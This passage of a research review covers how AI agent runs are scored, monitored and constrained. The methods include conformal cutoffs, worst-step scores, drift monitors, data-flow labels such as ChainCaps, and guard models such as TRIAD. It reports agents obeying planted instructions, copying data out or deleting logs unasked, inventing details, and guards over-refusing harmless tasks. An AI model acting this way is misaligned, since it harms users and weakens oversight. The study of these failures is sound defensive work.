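4. Combine each run's scores by noisy-OR, and do the same with its labels. With yes-or-no labels, a run counts as failed if any of its steps failed.
5. For each possible cutoff λ, accept the runs that score λ or less, and count the failures among them.
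6. Choose the largest λ for which (1 + accepted failures) / (n + 1) is at most α, the target risk.

When a new run scores above λ, the system searches again, calls a safer tool, gives up or asks a person. With 99 past runs and a target of 0.08, the cutoff may let through at most seven failures. The extra 1 in the numerator is a safety margin for the new run. Because of this margin, a company with a target of 0.001 would have to audit at least 999 runs, even if none of the accepted ones had failed.

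The method guarantees that the probability that a new run fails and the system accepts it is at most α. Steps within a run can depend on each other in any way. The method mainly assumes that whole runs are exchangeable, meaning that the new run comes from the same mix of tasks and conditions as the old ones. That assumption fails if a user adapts to the cutoff or the tools change. The labels must also be right. If the auditors recorded only wrong answers as failures, the method would control only wrong answers.

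Because only the ranking matters, the guarantee would also hold with the maximum in place of noisy-OR. A rule that ranks runs poorly would lead to more interventions, but accepted failures would stay within the target. The experiments mainly compare the score for the whole run with scores for parts of it, such as the final answer, so they don't show whether noisy-OR or the maximum ranks runs better.

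#### Adding the cost of interventions

A system can meet any target by stopping every run. Opoku and Banahene therefore add a second choice. Among the cutoffs that meet the target, they pick the one that minimises

R(λ) + η × I(λ),

where R is the share of past runs that were accepted and failed, I is the share that the system would have interrupted, and η is the cost of an interruption relative to an accepted failure. Suppose one cutoff gives a risk of 0.07 with 20% of runs interrupted, and a stricter one gives 0.03 with 50%. At η = 0.1 the totals are 0.09 and 0.08, so the stricter cutoff wins. At η = 0.2 they are 0.11 and 0.13, and the looser one wins.

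The costs affect only which cutoff is chosen from those that already meet the target. With the simple threshold for a single action, by contrast, the two costs alone determine how much risk is acceptable. A company that assigns a very high cost to interruptions therefore cannot use η to override α.

#### The live test

The largest practical difficulty is that conditions change. Opoku and Banahene adapt the method to this by giving more weight to past runs that resemble current ones and tightening the cutoff when few do. The guarantee then becomes approximate, and the operator has to estimate an extra term for how much current runs differ from past ones. They also propose an alarm that can stop a run early. If its assumptions hold, the chance that it ever sounds while the risk is acceptable stays below a chosen limit, however many steps the run has.

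Their live test used passages from SQuAD, a public set of questions about short texts. A scripted agent retrieved a passage, sometimes used a counting tool, checked whether the passage supported its answer, and then answered or stopped. It did not call a commercial language model. Halfway through, the researchers made retrieval harder and added more tool tasks. The target risk was 0.08.

| What the system scored | Accepted failures, as a share of all harder tasks |
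|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.355 |
| Prompt and retrieval only | 0.145 |
| Whole run, fixed cutoff | 0.229 |
| Whole run, adjusted for changed conditions | 0.055 |

The adjusted version met the target by intervening on 86.4% of the harder tasks and accepting the other 13.6%. The method counts accepted failures as a share of all tasks, so 0.055 means that about 40% of the runs it accepted contained a failure. Meeting the target therefore does not mean that 92% of accepted runs are sound. The conditions were extreme, with retrieval failing in 91.4% of the tasks, so the method was roughly right to stop most of them.

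In the live test, the fixed cutoff missed the target by a wide margin and did worse than scoring retrieval alone, even though it used the whole run. It had done well in simulations. Over 20 repetitions of one simulated task, accepted failures averaged 0.110 when the system scored only the final answer, 0.024 with the fixed cutoff and 0.019 with the adjusted one. Scoring the earlier steps can help, but the live result suggests that a cutoff may not work in conditions it was not set for.

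### Scores built on the worst steps

Tayebati and colleagues start from the idea that a few critical moments decide whether a task fails. At each step, TRACER measures how unexpected the model's own words were to it, whether the agent was repeating itself, whether a tool's output matched the call, and whether the user's reply fitted the agent's message. It takes the largest of these signals, after weighting, as the step's risk r_t. The score for the whole run is

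(1 − w) × (average of the riskiest steps) + w × (maximum),

where w is between 0 and 1. A high w makes the score respond mostly to a single bad moment, and a low w makes it respond more to repeated trouble.

TRACER was tested with three models from 2025 on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The AUC here is the probability that a random failed task scores higher than a random successful one, so 0.5 is chance. TRACER's AUC ranged from 0.673 to 0.809 across the nine combinations of model and business. It beat four other uncertainty measures in every combination, and the best of those four reached between 0.533 and 0.686.

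This is weaker support for focusing on the worst steps than it appears, because the other measures differed both in the signals they used and in how they combined them, and either difference could explain the gain. The researchers did compare the maximum with addition and two other methods, but they were combining signals within a step, not ratings across steps. The maximum did best every time, though its lead over addition was 0.03 or less in eight of the nine pairs.

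The mathematical argument for TRACER relies on a sum. Tayebati and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the probability of a breakdown is at most a constant times the total risk of the K riskiest steps, plus a term for the remaining steps. The bound is only tight if the remaining steps contribute little, so it suits a plan with two or three dangerous steps much better than one with the 200 small deletions.

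He and colleagues discuss the mean, the maximum and the 95th percentile. Their test set has 216 runs in matched pairs. In each pair, one run stays on task, while the other begins the same way and then uses ordinary system tools for something the user never requested, such as copying data out or deleting logs. A model gave every step three scores from 0 to 1 for how far it departed from the agent's role (r), the user's goal (g) and the evidence the agent had seen (e). The researchers combined these scores into a distance, √(r² + g² + e²), and took its 95th percentile over the run.

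They reject the mean because it may hide a short but critical departure, and the maximum because one badly misjudged step can determine it. They report that the 95th percentile was more consistent across models, but they give no figures for the other two rules. The runs also averaged only 4.92 steps. At that length, the 95th percentile is the maximum or close to it, depending on the method of calculation, so the test cannot distinguish the two rules.

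With the percentile, which is very close to the maximum, the AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 for three scoring models. The best of nine simpler measures, applied to single steps, reached 0.73. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers counted every step of a drifting run as positive, including the innocent ones before it went off course. Even so, the percentile separated the two kinds of run almost perfectly once the step ratings took the task into account. For short runs, at least, better step ratings probably matter more than a better way of combining them.

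The online monitor from He and colleagues uses another rule, intermediate between the maximum and the sum. After each step, it updates a running total, s_t = γ s_{t−1} + u_t, where u_t is the latest step's score and γ is a number below 1 that gradually reduces the weight of old scores. It raises an alarm when either the latest score or the running total crosses a threshold. If γ were 0.8, a constant score of u could never push the total above 5u, so length alone would have a limited effect. Several moderate departures in a row can still set off the alarm, but a departure 50 steps ago counts for almost nothing.

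### Finding the dangerous step

Anyone acting on the maximum needs to know which step produced it and whether that step is really the dangerous one. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou et al., 2026) tests how well models find such steps, using 596 runs with an average of 24 steps. The danger in these runs comes from the agent's own mistakes, such as making a payment without confirming the recipient, and not from attacks. Because the benchmark excludes errors without serious consequences, it comes closer to measuring harm than the other experiments do, although its labels mark risky steps, not damage that occurred.

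The results use F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a model finds most of the risky cases and raises few false alarms. The main comparison covers the 536 synthetic runs.

| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the run is risky | 80.3 | 91.0 |
| Find the risky steps | 59.4 | 89.6 |
| Find them and name the type of mistake, out of 12 | 36.7 | 73.2 |

The last row is the strict score. Changing how much the models reasoned before answering made little difference, and the best strict score in those trials was 37.9. That score is low partly because naming the mistake is difficult, which a most-dangerous-step rule doesn't require. The middle row is more relevant to such a rule, but its scoring is lenient. It counts an answer as correct if it is within three steps of the labelled one, a window of seven steps in a run of about 24. Risky runs contain a little over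 two risky steps on average, so a guess has a fair chance of landing near one.

To settle the labels, three people reviewed 1,147 candidate runs. They agreed unanimously on only 71%, and Wang and colleagues kept only runs that all three had accepted, so everyday cases are likely to be less clear than those in the benchmark.

A model can rate a plan correctly while blaming the wrong step. If it rates a harmless search as high-risk and misses a dangerous payment, the plan's maximum rating is still high, so the system still stops the plan. This works when the system stops whole plans, but much less well when it checks each action just before it runs, because an alarm three steps after the payment is too late. Wang and colleagues also cut risky runs off right after the first risky action and mixed them with an equal number of harmless beginnings. The best model then scored 64.4 on deciding whether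 the run was risky, and most models tended to call the runs safe. This score is not directly comparable with the full-test score because the mix of cases differs, but the two scores suggest that models often recognise danger only from what happens later.

The most dangerous step may also not be the one that needs fixing. Suppose the office agent fails to find the partner's address and makes up a plausible one. Wang and colleagues would label the invention as the risky step, while a rule based on the maximum would probably pick the email, where the harm occurs. A person who checks the email may see a normal report going to a normal-looking address. The low scores for finding risky steps thus weaken the claim that the maximum is easy to audit, because the one step it gives the auditor to examine is often the wrong one. If the agent removes or changes that step, the system should rate the whole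 plan again before letting it run, because the actual danger may remain.

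## Harm that comes from how steps connect

A reviewer who rates each step in isolation cannot take into account what an earlier step put into its input. To see what this misses, suppose that in step 3 the office agent fills in a report template from a source that it names, and compare two versions of the plan:

- In plan A, the template takes its figures from the totals computed in step 2.
- In plan B, the template takes the customer rows read in step 1.

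The other four steps are the same. In both plans, the email call names the same file and the same recipient.

Rated alone, step 3 gets 0.01 in both plans because it only creates a file inside the company, where customer rows are allowed. The email gets 0.05 in both because a reviewer who can't tell what is in the report has to allow for the same chance that it contains customer details. Both plans therefore keep the office plan's original five ratings, although only plan B sends customer rows to the partner.

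Any rule that computes a plan's risk from these ratings alone is a function f(p_1, …, p_5), so it gives the two plans the same score because their ratings are the same. This is true of the maximum, noisy-OR and even a formula fitted to a million past plans. Any threshold therefore stops both plans or neither. Rating each step more accurately in isolation doesn't help either. If 5% of all such emails contain customer rows, 0.05 is already the correct rating for an email about which nothing else is known.

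A reviewer that reads the earlier steps could rate plan B's email close to 1. Claude Code's classifier, for example, receives most earlier tool calls, so its input could show which source the template used. But it would have to link that source to the email, possibly hundreds of calls later.

Another approach is to check which tools the agent has. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two sets of capabilities can each be safe alone but unsafe together. The proof needs only one rule with two conditions. For example, if a leak requires both access to customer data and the ability to send email, an agent with only one of these cannot leak anything, but an agent with both can. Spera concedes that the counterexample is deliberately minimal and that security researchers have studied the effect for decades. Still, the result shows that an agent's tools have to be checked together.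 Plans A and B use the same tools, though, so this check gives them the same verdict too, and a system has to track where the data goes to tell them apart.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and passes the label on to everything derived from it. The label can record how confidential the data is, where it may go or how much to trust it. In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use labels that list where data may go. Their system is a proxy, a program that all calls between an agent and its tools pass through.

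ChainCaps gives each value a budget, which is the set of actions that may still use it. Each permission has a scope, such as writing to one folder or sending to one web address. When a tool t combines the values x_1, …, x_k into an output y, the new budget is

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x_1) ∩ … ∩ B(x_k),

where Pass(t) is the most that the tool's description allows its output to do. The output keeps only the permissions that all its inputs share. Before any action with an outside effect, ChainCaps checks that every value that contributed to the action's arguments still permits it.

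An intersection can remove permissions but never add them. So if an action goes ahead without a special release, every source that contributed to it must have had permission for that action from the start. Jiang and colleagues call this non-amplification.

They use a set of permissions because a single scale of secrecy does not fit many company rules. A customer table might be allowed in the finance system but not in an email, while a marketing brochure might be allowed in an email but not in the finance system. With ten destinations, there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations of permissions. A system with one label per value would need a label for each combination, while a budget needs only ten yes-or-no entries.

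### The office plan under ChainCaps

Suppose the company allows the agent to show customer data to the employee, save it in the file store, and use it when deleting files in the temporary folder. ChainCaps would then handle the five steps as follows:

1. The agent reads the customer table, and the rows receive these three permissions. The rows also enter the model's context, the text from which it produces its next output. ChainCaps limits the context to the same permissions, and everything the model writes afterwards inherits the limit.
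2. The agent computes the totals. They come from the rows, so they have the same three permissions.
3. The agent writes the report to the file store, which the budget permits. The report inherits the budget.
4. The agent deletes the temporary copy. The model wrote the file's path after reading the rows, so ChainCaps checks the deletion against the budget. It passes, but if the company had left deletion off the list, ChainCaps would have blocked it even though no data would have leaked.
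5. The agent tries to email the report. This requires permission to send to the partner's address, which the customer table never had, so ChainCaps blocks the email.

ChainCaps blocks the last step in both plans. This protects the rows in plan B, but it also stops the employee from sending the totals in plan A, which they were entitled to send. The intersection rule cannot represent that a total reveals less than the rows it was computed from.

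The labels in this example stop both plans, so someone has to decide whether to release each report. ChainCaps accepts a signed token that works once, for one request and for data with one history. An approver could issue a token for the report built from the totals, and that token would not work for plan B's report, which has a different history.

### Tests and limits

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps with five models on 82 tasks, running each task three times. In 56 of the tasks, an attack tried to move restricted data to a forbidden destination or use it to authorise a forbidden action. The other 26 tasks were harmless. Attacks succeeded in 25.2% to 67.8% of runs without ChainCaps, depending on the model, and in 0% to 4.8% with it. The models completed all the harmless tasks without ChainCaps and 96% to 100% of them with it. The ChainCaps proxy added a median delay of 0.13 milliseconds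 per tool call, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to respond.

The team also replayed recorded attack runs through simplified versions of two other defences. On the runs from GPT-5.1, ChainCaps blocked 59.5%, a defence with one secrecy label per value blocked 16.1%, and one that isolated each tool blocked 10.1%. The simplified versions implement only the central idea of each system, so the result is better evidence for destination-specific labels than for how the full systems would rank.

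All of this depends on the tool descriptions, which specify what data a tool supplies, what it can do and what its output may be used for. In a separate test, the team varied the quality of these descriptions.

| Who or what produced the descriptions | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100% | 100% |
| Authors following a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive authors | 27.3% | 50% |

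Poor descriptions let most attacks through and also stopped half of the legitimate work. A company therefore cannot assume that careless descriptions will err on the safe side. The main results used expert descriptions, so they show what ChainCaps can do when the descriptions are good.

Jiang and colleagues limit their guarantee in three ways:

- It covers explicit flows, in which data moves from one value to another. It does not cover hidden channels or information carried in a model's internal state.
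- It assumes that the tool descriptions are correct. A malicious tool with a false description can defeat it.
- It covers only movement that the proxy can observe. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved scripts or shell commands, whose effects the proxy sees only in part.

The labels also do not prevent harm that involves no restricted data. If a user splits a harmful goal into steps that use only public information, the labels allow every value to be sent anywhere.

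### One policy for a whole session

ChainCaps follows individual values while the agent works. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes the Dynamic Security Control Compositor, developed at Microsoft. Before a session begins, the compositor combines the policies of all the tools the agent has requested into one set of controls, or rejects the combination.

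Each tool's policy states the highest sensitivity of the data it handles (public, internal, confidential or restricted), whether the tool sends data outside, and whether its data must stay inside. It also lists the parts of the network where the tool may run, the longest permitted session, and settings for controls from a US government security catalogue. The compositor works in four steps:

1. It rejects policies that contradict each other outright, such as one that forbids external transmission and another that permits operation on the public internet.
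2. For each security control, it takes the strictest setting that any of the tools has.
3. It gives the session the highest sensitivity found among the tools, carries over any ban on sending data outside, and keeps only the network zones that all the tools share. It rejects the session if no zone remains, or if confidential data would share the session with a tool that sends data outside.
4. It compares the strictest controls with the combined data flow and rejects any conflict.

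The session's sensitivity is a maximum, as in the most-dangerous-step rule. The compositor can still detect a connection between steps because it considers that maximum together with whether any tool sends data outside. A single risk rating for each step merges these two properties, so it can't show that one step supplies sensitive data and another can send it outside.

Checking tools in pairs would miss conflicts that can arise only among three or more. Suppose one tool may run in zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Every pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three.

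The compositor has two modes. In clearance mode, the default, every tool must be approved for the most sensitive data in the session. In taint mode, a tool with a lower approval may process that data, but the output keeps the higher sensitivity label and still may not leave the company. Schneider and colleagues ran both modes on every combination of 16 policies, which together covered 32 tools.

| Combinations | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
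|---|---|---|
| 120 pairs of policies | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| 560 sets of three policies | 95.5% | 60.5% |

These figures depend on how the researchers spread the policies over the four sensitivity levels. In clearance mode, 91 of the 95 blocked pairs failed because the two policies had different levels. The figures are not error rates, since the test involved no attacks or real tasks.

The email policy cannot be combined with any of the other 15 policies in either mode, so the office agent could not start plan A. Both modes also reject an agent that can read files and search the web, as many coding agents do every day, because the catalogue treats file reading as confidential and web search as outbound.

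Tool policies give only the highest sensitivity of data a tool might handle, but a file reader might in practice open only public documents. A second phase therefore tracks the files and records the agent actually opens. In one demonstration, an agent reads public documents and then queries employee salaries, and the compositor ends the session when the agent tries to upload something to the cloud. The researchers demonstrated this phase on only three scenarios.

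Schneider and colleagues defend the strictness by arguing that an administrator can correct a policy that blocks legitimate work, but nobody can undo a leak. They also suggest dividing long tasks into smaller sessions, so the office agent could compute the totals in one session and send them in another. But the second session has to start at the sensitivity level of the data it receives, so the compositor would reject it too unless someone first reclassified the totals.

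### How often approved skills become unsafe together

Most measurements of how often safe parts combine into something unsafe come from skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users install to extend an agent. Marketplaces usually scan each skill separately, but an agent with several skills installed can pass data from one to another.

For *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 1,520 skills from a public registry called ClawHub. They searched the text and code of each skill for eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and defined ten forbidden combinations. A skill failed if it contained a forbidden combination by itself. The 651 skills that passed form 211,575 pairs, and in 22.25% of them, the two skills together had a forbidden combination. The most common combination was file reading plus outgoing network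 access.

Many of these were false alarms. For instance, the scanner could mark a skill as having network access because its documentation mentioned networking. The researchers therefore sampled 200 matches between a pair and a forbidden combination. Two models assessed the matches, and a person made the final decision. After weighting by how common each combination was, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of the matches were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). That corresponds to about 4% of all pairs, assuming that each pair's matches are either all real or all false.

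The estimate rests on few cases. Matches for file reading plus network access account for 42.7% of the weight, and the human judge confirmed two of the 20 in the sample. Two more confirmations would have raised the estimate from 18.2% to about 22.5%. There was only one human judge, who saw the models' verdicts before deciding. A pair counts as risky if its parts could be combined to cause harm, whether or not an agent would ever combine them.

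*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that also checks whether data can get from one skill to the next. It links two skills only if the agent can see the first one's output, the agent can supply the second one's input, the data types are compatible, and the skills' files support these conclusions. It then looks for paths along which private data or untrusted content reaches a forbidden operation.

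Among 1,062 popular skills, matching risk tags alone produced 829,462 links, far too many to review. The full method left 13 chains, and the researchers got all 13 to work in an isolated test environment, each in at least one of three agent programs. Of 1,500 trials on a random sample of the tag-matched links, 16.5% succeeded. Following the data removed most of the false alarms, just as it separates plan A from plan B.

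The detector found 612 unsafe chains in the full set of 13,598 skills that ClawHub had marked clean. In 84 of these chains (13.7%), a second commercial scanner had rated every skill safe. In most of the others, it had flagged at least one skill but had not identified the chain. The true number of unsafe chains may be higher because the detector limits how many links and candidates it examines.

Neither count gives the share of actual tasks that go wrong. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, ran skills in a sandbox and recorded whether the environment ended in a harmful state. In cases where one skill finds a target and another acts on it, up to 33.6% of runs with the skills combined ended in a harmful state, compared with almost none with either skill alone. The researchers built these cases to expose the problem, so the rate does not describe ordinary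 use.

They also found that harm can occur without any confidential data moving. A favourable report from a security-review skill can make a later, risky installation look legitimate. An agent can also mistake advice for permission. When earlier skills had supplied advisory comments, approvals of risky requests rose from 15.7% to 27.0%. Preventing either problem would take a trust label rather than a label that lists where data may go. The trust label would record that a comment is only advisory and that no later step may treat it as an approval.

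### When labels spread too far

The main objection to data labels is that they spread until most useful work stops, a problem known as label creep. A single confidential row can restrict everything the agent writes afterwards, even a lunch invitation. The high completion rates for ChainCaps are only a partial answer to this objection, because it wrongly blocked 45% of a harder set of harmless tasks.

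*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates label creep in groups of agents that pass data to each other. Each agent keeps the most sensitive label it has received, and nothing removes a label. The researchers measured the share of tool calls that introduce sensitive data or run under a sensitive label. That share was lower when agents could communicate directly, because fewer intermediaries picked up the label. Using more agents also lowered it, as did giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents. But more agents can mean many more connections to monitor, and even the ideal layout did not stop labels from spreading.

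The simulation used no language models or real workloads. Its measure also overstates the loss because it counts every call made under a sensitive label. ChainCaps would allow most such calls in the office plan, including the one that computes the totals, and block only the email. The simulation still supports the conclusion that rearranging agents is not enough and that a system also needs a way to remove labels.

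#### Explicit release rules

A release rule, or declassification rule, states when restricted data may lose its label. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents with limited permissions, draws on an older scheme that classifies such rules by what they release, who may release it, where and when. For the office agent, a rule might allow the finance manager to release totals covering at least 50 customers to the partner's address after the quarter closes. Without the minimum, the manager could release a total for a single customer, which would reveal that customer's data.

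A model can help apply such a rule, but an attacker might try to manipulate the model. *SafeFlow* (2026), a defence for groups of agents, lets a model point to evidence but does not let its explanation authorise a release. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) relies more heavily on a model. A separate model call receives only the protected records and the proposed output, and approves the output only if it is unrelated to the records. This could remove the inherited label from the lunch invitation. It would still block the totals, which come from the records, so the company would also need a rule of the first kind.

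#### Narrower labels

A system can also attach labels to smaller units. ChainCaps can reset the context's budget between tasks, which cut wrongly blocked tasks in the harder set from 45% to 20%. The reset is safe only if nothing from the earlier task remains in the context. *APPA* (2026) keeps labels within one trajectory and shares only a log of events outside it. It also accepts tools with incomplete labels, which reduces setup work, but missing labels limit what it can check.

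Labels can also be narrowed within a single context. One method identifies the inputs that influenced an output, then generates the output again from those inputs alone, so it doesn't inherit the other inputs' labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes soft labels, which estimate how much information an output carries about each source. The quarterly totals would then have a weak customer-data label, while a copied row would have a strong one. Someone would still have to decide how weak a label must be before the data may leave.

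#### Releasing a single value

If no general rule fits, a person can release one value for one purpose, as with the ChainCaps token. This leaves the label on the customer table and on everything else derived from it. But it requires someone's attention each time, so it suits a quarterly report better than an agent that sends hundreds of messages a day.

The approver also needs to see the report itself, or at least which data went into it. An approver who sees only the file name and recipient has no more information than the reviewer who rated both emails 0.05.

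## Checking a plan before it runs

Before step 1 of the office plan runs, the report does not exist yet, so a reviewer has only the employee's request, the list of tools, the order of the steps and any arguments the agent has already filled in. That is enough to find some problems. If step 3 names the customer rows as the template's source, as in plan B, the reviewer can stop the leak before the agent reads any data.

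The plan does not include what the tools will return, such as an out-of-date address for the partner. The user's real goal may also be missing from the plan, so some monitors check the whole session for a hidden goal.

How much a reviewer can learn in advance also depends on the agent. Some agents write out every call with its arguments before running any of them. A reviewer with the full list can connect the customer table in step 1 to the email in step 5, but has to forecast what the calls will return. Other agents, called ReAct agents, choose each call only after reading the last result, so they never produce a full plan to review. A reviewer can still check each call before it runs, using all the results so far, but can't see which calls will come later.

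### When a rating expires

A rating applies only to the plan that the reviewer read. The plan needs a new rating if the agent departs from it in a way that could change the risk:

- The agent uses a tool that the plan did not list. If the office agent looks up missing figures in the payroll system, the report may end up containing salaries.
- The agent sends something to a new destination. A second address on the email needs its own check, even if it belongs to the same partner.
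- The scope grows. Instead of deleting one temporary copy, the agent empties the temporary folder.
- A step fails and the agent finds another route. If the mail server rejects the report as too large, the agent might upload it and send a public link, which anyone could open.

The new rating should cover all the remaining steps, not just the changed one, because the payroll lookup stays inside the company but the danger comes from the email two or three steps later.

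Software can detect most of these changes. It can store the approved tools, destinations and file paths with the rating, check each call against them, and request a new rating if anything differs. But the emails in plans A and B have the same recipient and file name, so the software must also store where the data came from.

A risk rating can become outdated even if the agent follows the plan exactly. Suppose a colleague saves new work in the temporary file after the reviewer has approved its deletion. The same call would now destroy that work. The remedy is to check the relevant fact again just before the action, as Claude Code does when it looks for unsaved changes.

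### Rating the request, the tool and their combination

*SafeToolBench* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models find risks in a list of tool calls before any of them runs. The benchmark has 1,200 risky requests in 16 everyday domains, such as banking and health care. Half involve one app and half involve several. Each request comes with its planned tool calls and could lead to a privacy leak, property damage, physical injury, or biased or offensive content.

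Their method, SafeInstructTool, has a model score nine dimensions:

- For the request, the model scores how sensitive the data is, how harmful and how urgent the request is, and how often it uses tools.
- For each tool, it scores how sensitive the required inputs are, what type of operation the tool performs, and how far the effects could reach.
- For the request and tool together, it scores whether the call fits the request and how sensitive the actual values are.

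If U is the total for the request, T_j the total for the tool in call j, and C_j the total for the combination, the plan's score is

S = U + max_j (T_j + C_j).

A plan that scores above 10 needs confirmation before it runs. The score adds the request's own risk to that of the most dangerous step, so it has the same weakness as the most-dangerous-step rule. In the office plan, the email would probably be the highest-scoring call. The customer rows in plan B would then affect the total only if they made step 3 score higher than the email.

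The table gives the share of risky requests that two of the models flagged.

| Model and method | Several apps | One app |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple question about risk | 26.4% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, nine dimensions | 45.5% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o, simple question about risk | 71.5% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o, nine dimensions | 83.0% | 80.7% |

Scoring the dimensions separately helped both models. GPT-4o's remaining errors most often involved the combination of request and tool (47%). For example, one request set an air conditioner to 0 degrees overnight. Adjusting an air conditioner is not suspicious in itself, but that temperature is dangerous.

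These figures include no false positive rate because all 1,200 requests are risky. A reviewer that flagged everything would score 100%, so part of the gain could come from flagging more readily. The comparison may also favour GPT-4o, which wrote the requests and rated the risk of each from 1 to 10. Xia and colleagues dropped every request that GPT-4o rated below 7.

### How safely agents plan for themselves

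An outside reviewer would have less to do if agents avoided risky plans. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 570 cases built from 65 scenarios and nine types of planning risk. Each case has a request, simulated tools and its own written criteria for safe behaviour.

The agent works through the case one tool call at a time. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then reads the full record and judges the agent's stated plans, its choice of tools, the arguments it passes to them and its reactions to results. A single unsafe step makes the whole run unsafe, even if it causes no harm. The benchmark therefore measures how safely an agent plans during a run, rather than how well someone can rate a plan beforehand. To check the judge, two people reviewed 216 runs. They agreed on 210, and DeepSeek-R1 gave the same label on 202 of those.

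| Type of planning risk | Safe runs, average of 13 models | Safe runs, best model |
|---|---|---|
| Doing subtasks in a harmful order | 28.7% | 61.8% |
| Following instructions too literally | 38.0% | 71.0% |
| Acting on a false assumption | 7.4% | 26.5% |
| Wasting time or money | 40.9% | 95.5% |
| Completing a harmful goal split into steps | 33.8% | 98.5% |
| Believing an invented history | 29.8% | 92.4% |
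| Obeying instructions planted in files or results | 27.3% | 93.9% |
| Acting on out-of-date information | 31.4% | 100% |
| Obeying a direct attempt to override the rules | 38.6% | 98.5% |

The first four types involve a well-meaning user and the other five an adversary. On the adversarial types, the best models handled nearly all cases and the weakest almost none, so the averages don't show how much the models differed. Every model did poorly on false assumptions. In one case, a user wants show tickets for "the product leads" and asks the agent to pay with the card they used last time. The agent finds several saved cards and has no list of names. Asking the user would have counted as safe, but models usually filled in the missing details themselves. Instructing them to pause when a request was ambiguous or the stakes were high improved results only modestly and unevenly.

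The scores of individual models are less certain. In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safe in 94% of the cases with a direct attempt to override the rules and in 6% of those with a false assumption. In a side experiment that reran ten cases of each type, it scored 20% and 60%, so the results evidently depend heavily on the run, the choice of cases or both. The finding about false assumptions is more reliable, because the other five models in the rerun scored 10% or less on those cases. None of the 13 models dates from 2026, so newer agents may do better.

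If the employee gives no address for the "partner" and the office agent finds two firms with similar names, it will probably pick one. A reviewer should treat any name, address or amount as unconfirmed if the agent, rather than the employee, supplied it.

### Knowing a risk and avoiding it

Models often take risks that they recognise when someone asks. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, measured this with 328 records in which an agent had done something risky. They turned each record into three tests:

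1. In the knowledge test, the model reads a short description of the situation and the action, and says whether the action is risky.
2. In the identification test, it reads the actual record, with all its tool calls and results, and answers the same question.
3. In the execution test, it receives the record up to the point just before the risky action and continues as the agent.

Across nine models, pass rates were above 98% on the first test and averaged 78.2% on the second and 13.3% on the third. GPT-4o, for example, scored 99.7%, 81.1% and 9.1%. The gap between identifying a risk and avoiding it was not clearly smaller in more capable models or in DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length.

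The design of the tests explains part of the gap. Every record contains a risky action, so a model that always answered "yes" would score perfectly on the first two tests. The small Llama 3.1 8B beat GPT-4 on the identification test, 85.1% to 60.4%, which may reflect a tendency to answer "yes" more than judgement. The execution test starts from situations in which earlier agents had already gone wrong, and passing it requires a perfect safety score, so the 13.3% pass rate does not mean that agents act unsafely in 87% of ordinary tasks.

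The same paper offers better evidence for a separate review. Tang and colleagues gave the proposed action to a second copy of the same model, used only to criticise it, and then let the agent try again. Before the review, another model call summarised the record in general terms. In one example involving financial data, the reviewer flagged the date range when it had no summary, but with a summary it flagged that the user had never agreed to share the data. Across eight models, the average pass rate on the execution test was 14% for the plain agent, 45% with safety instructions in its prompt and 69% with the separate reviewer. Average helpfulness on a 0–3 scale was almost the same with the instructions (1.17) as with the reviewer (1.18).

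An agent should therefore not approve its own plan in the same run that produced it. A fresh call to the same model can catch many problems, because judging an action is a different task from finishing the job. But it will probably share the agent's factual mistakes, and a reviewer that receives only the agent's account of the plan cannot discover them. The models in these tests date from 2023 to early 2025, so the size of the gap may differ in 2026 models.

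### Sending a step back for revision

Sun and colleagues put a separate reviewer inside the agent's loop. Their framework, TRIAD, uses the guard model Tri-Guard to check a ReAct agent as follows:

1. The agent explains its next action and proposes a tool call.
2. Tri-Guard receives the user's request, the history, the proposal and the list of tools. It comments on the user's intent, the agent's reasoning, the action itself, how well the action fits the request, and any security problem, and then gives its verdict.
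3. If the verdict is "proceed", the call runs. If it is "refuse", the agent explains why it cannot help and the task ends.
4. If the verdict is "update", the agent reads the comments and proposes another action, which goes back to step 2. After three failed attempts, the run stops without making the call.

Long loops were rare. Of 1,885 updates, 93.4% led to a "proceed" or "refuse" after one revision, and only 2.5% reached the limit.

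The researchers trained Tri-Guard on 5,288 agent tasks to recognise when to ask for a revision. They labelled harmless runs "proceed", runs with a harmful request "refuse", and runs in which the agent had followed a planted instruction "update". GPT-5.4, a larger model, wrote the comments. The training mainly improved task completion. With the same small model in the same framework, agents completed 26.5% of legitimate tasks before training and 72.7% after, because the untrained model usually refused the whole task. The share of instructions planted in tool results that the model let through rose slightly, from 5.4% to 7.8%.

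TRIAD's false alarms are clearest on AgentHarm, a benchmark with both harmful and harmless tasks. The table gives the share of tasks each agent refused, first alone and then with TRIAD.

| Agent | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 11.4% → 88.6% | 1.1% → 17.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.8% → 89.2% | 1.1% → 19.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.0% → 88.6% | 0% → 12.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.3% → 81.3% | 4.0% → 13.6% |

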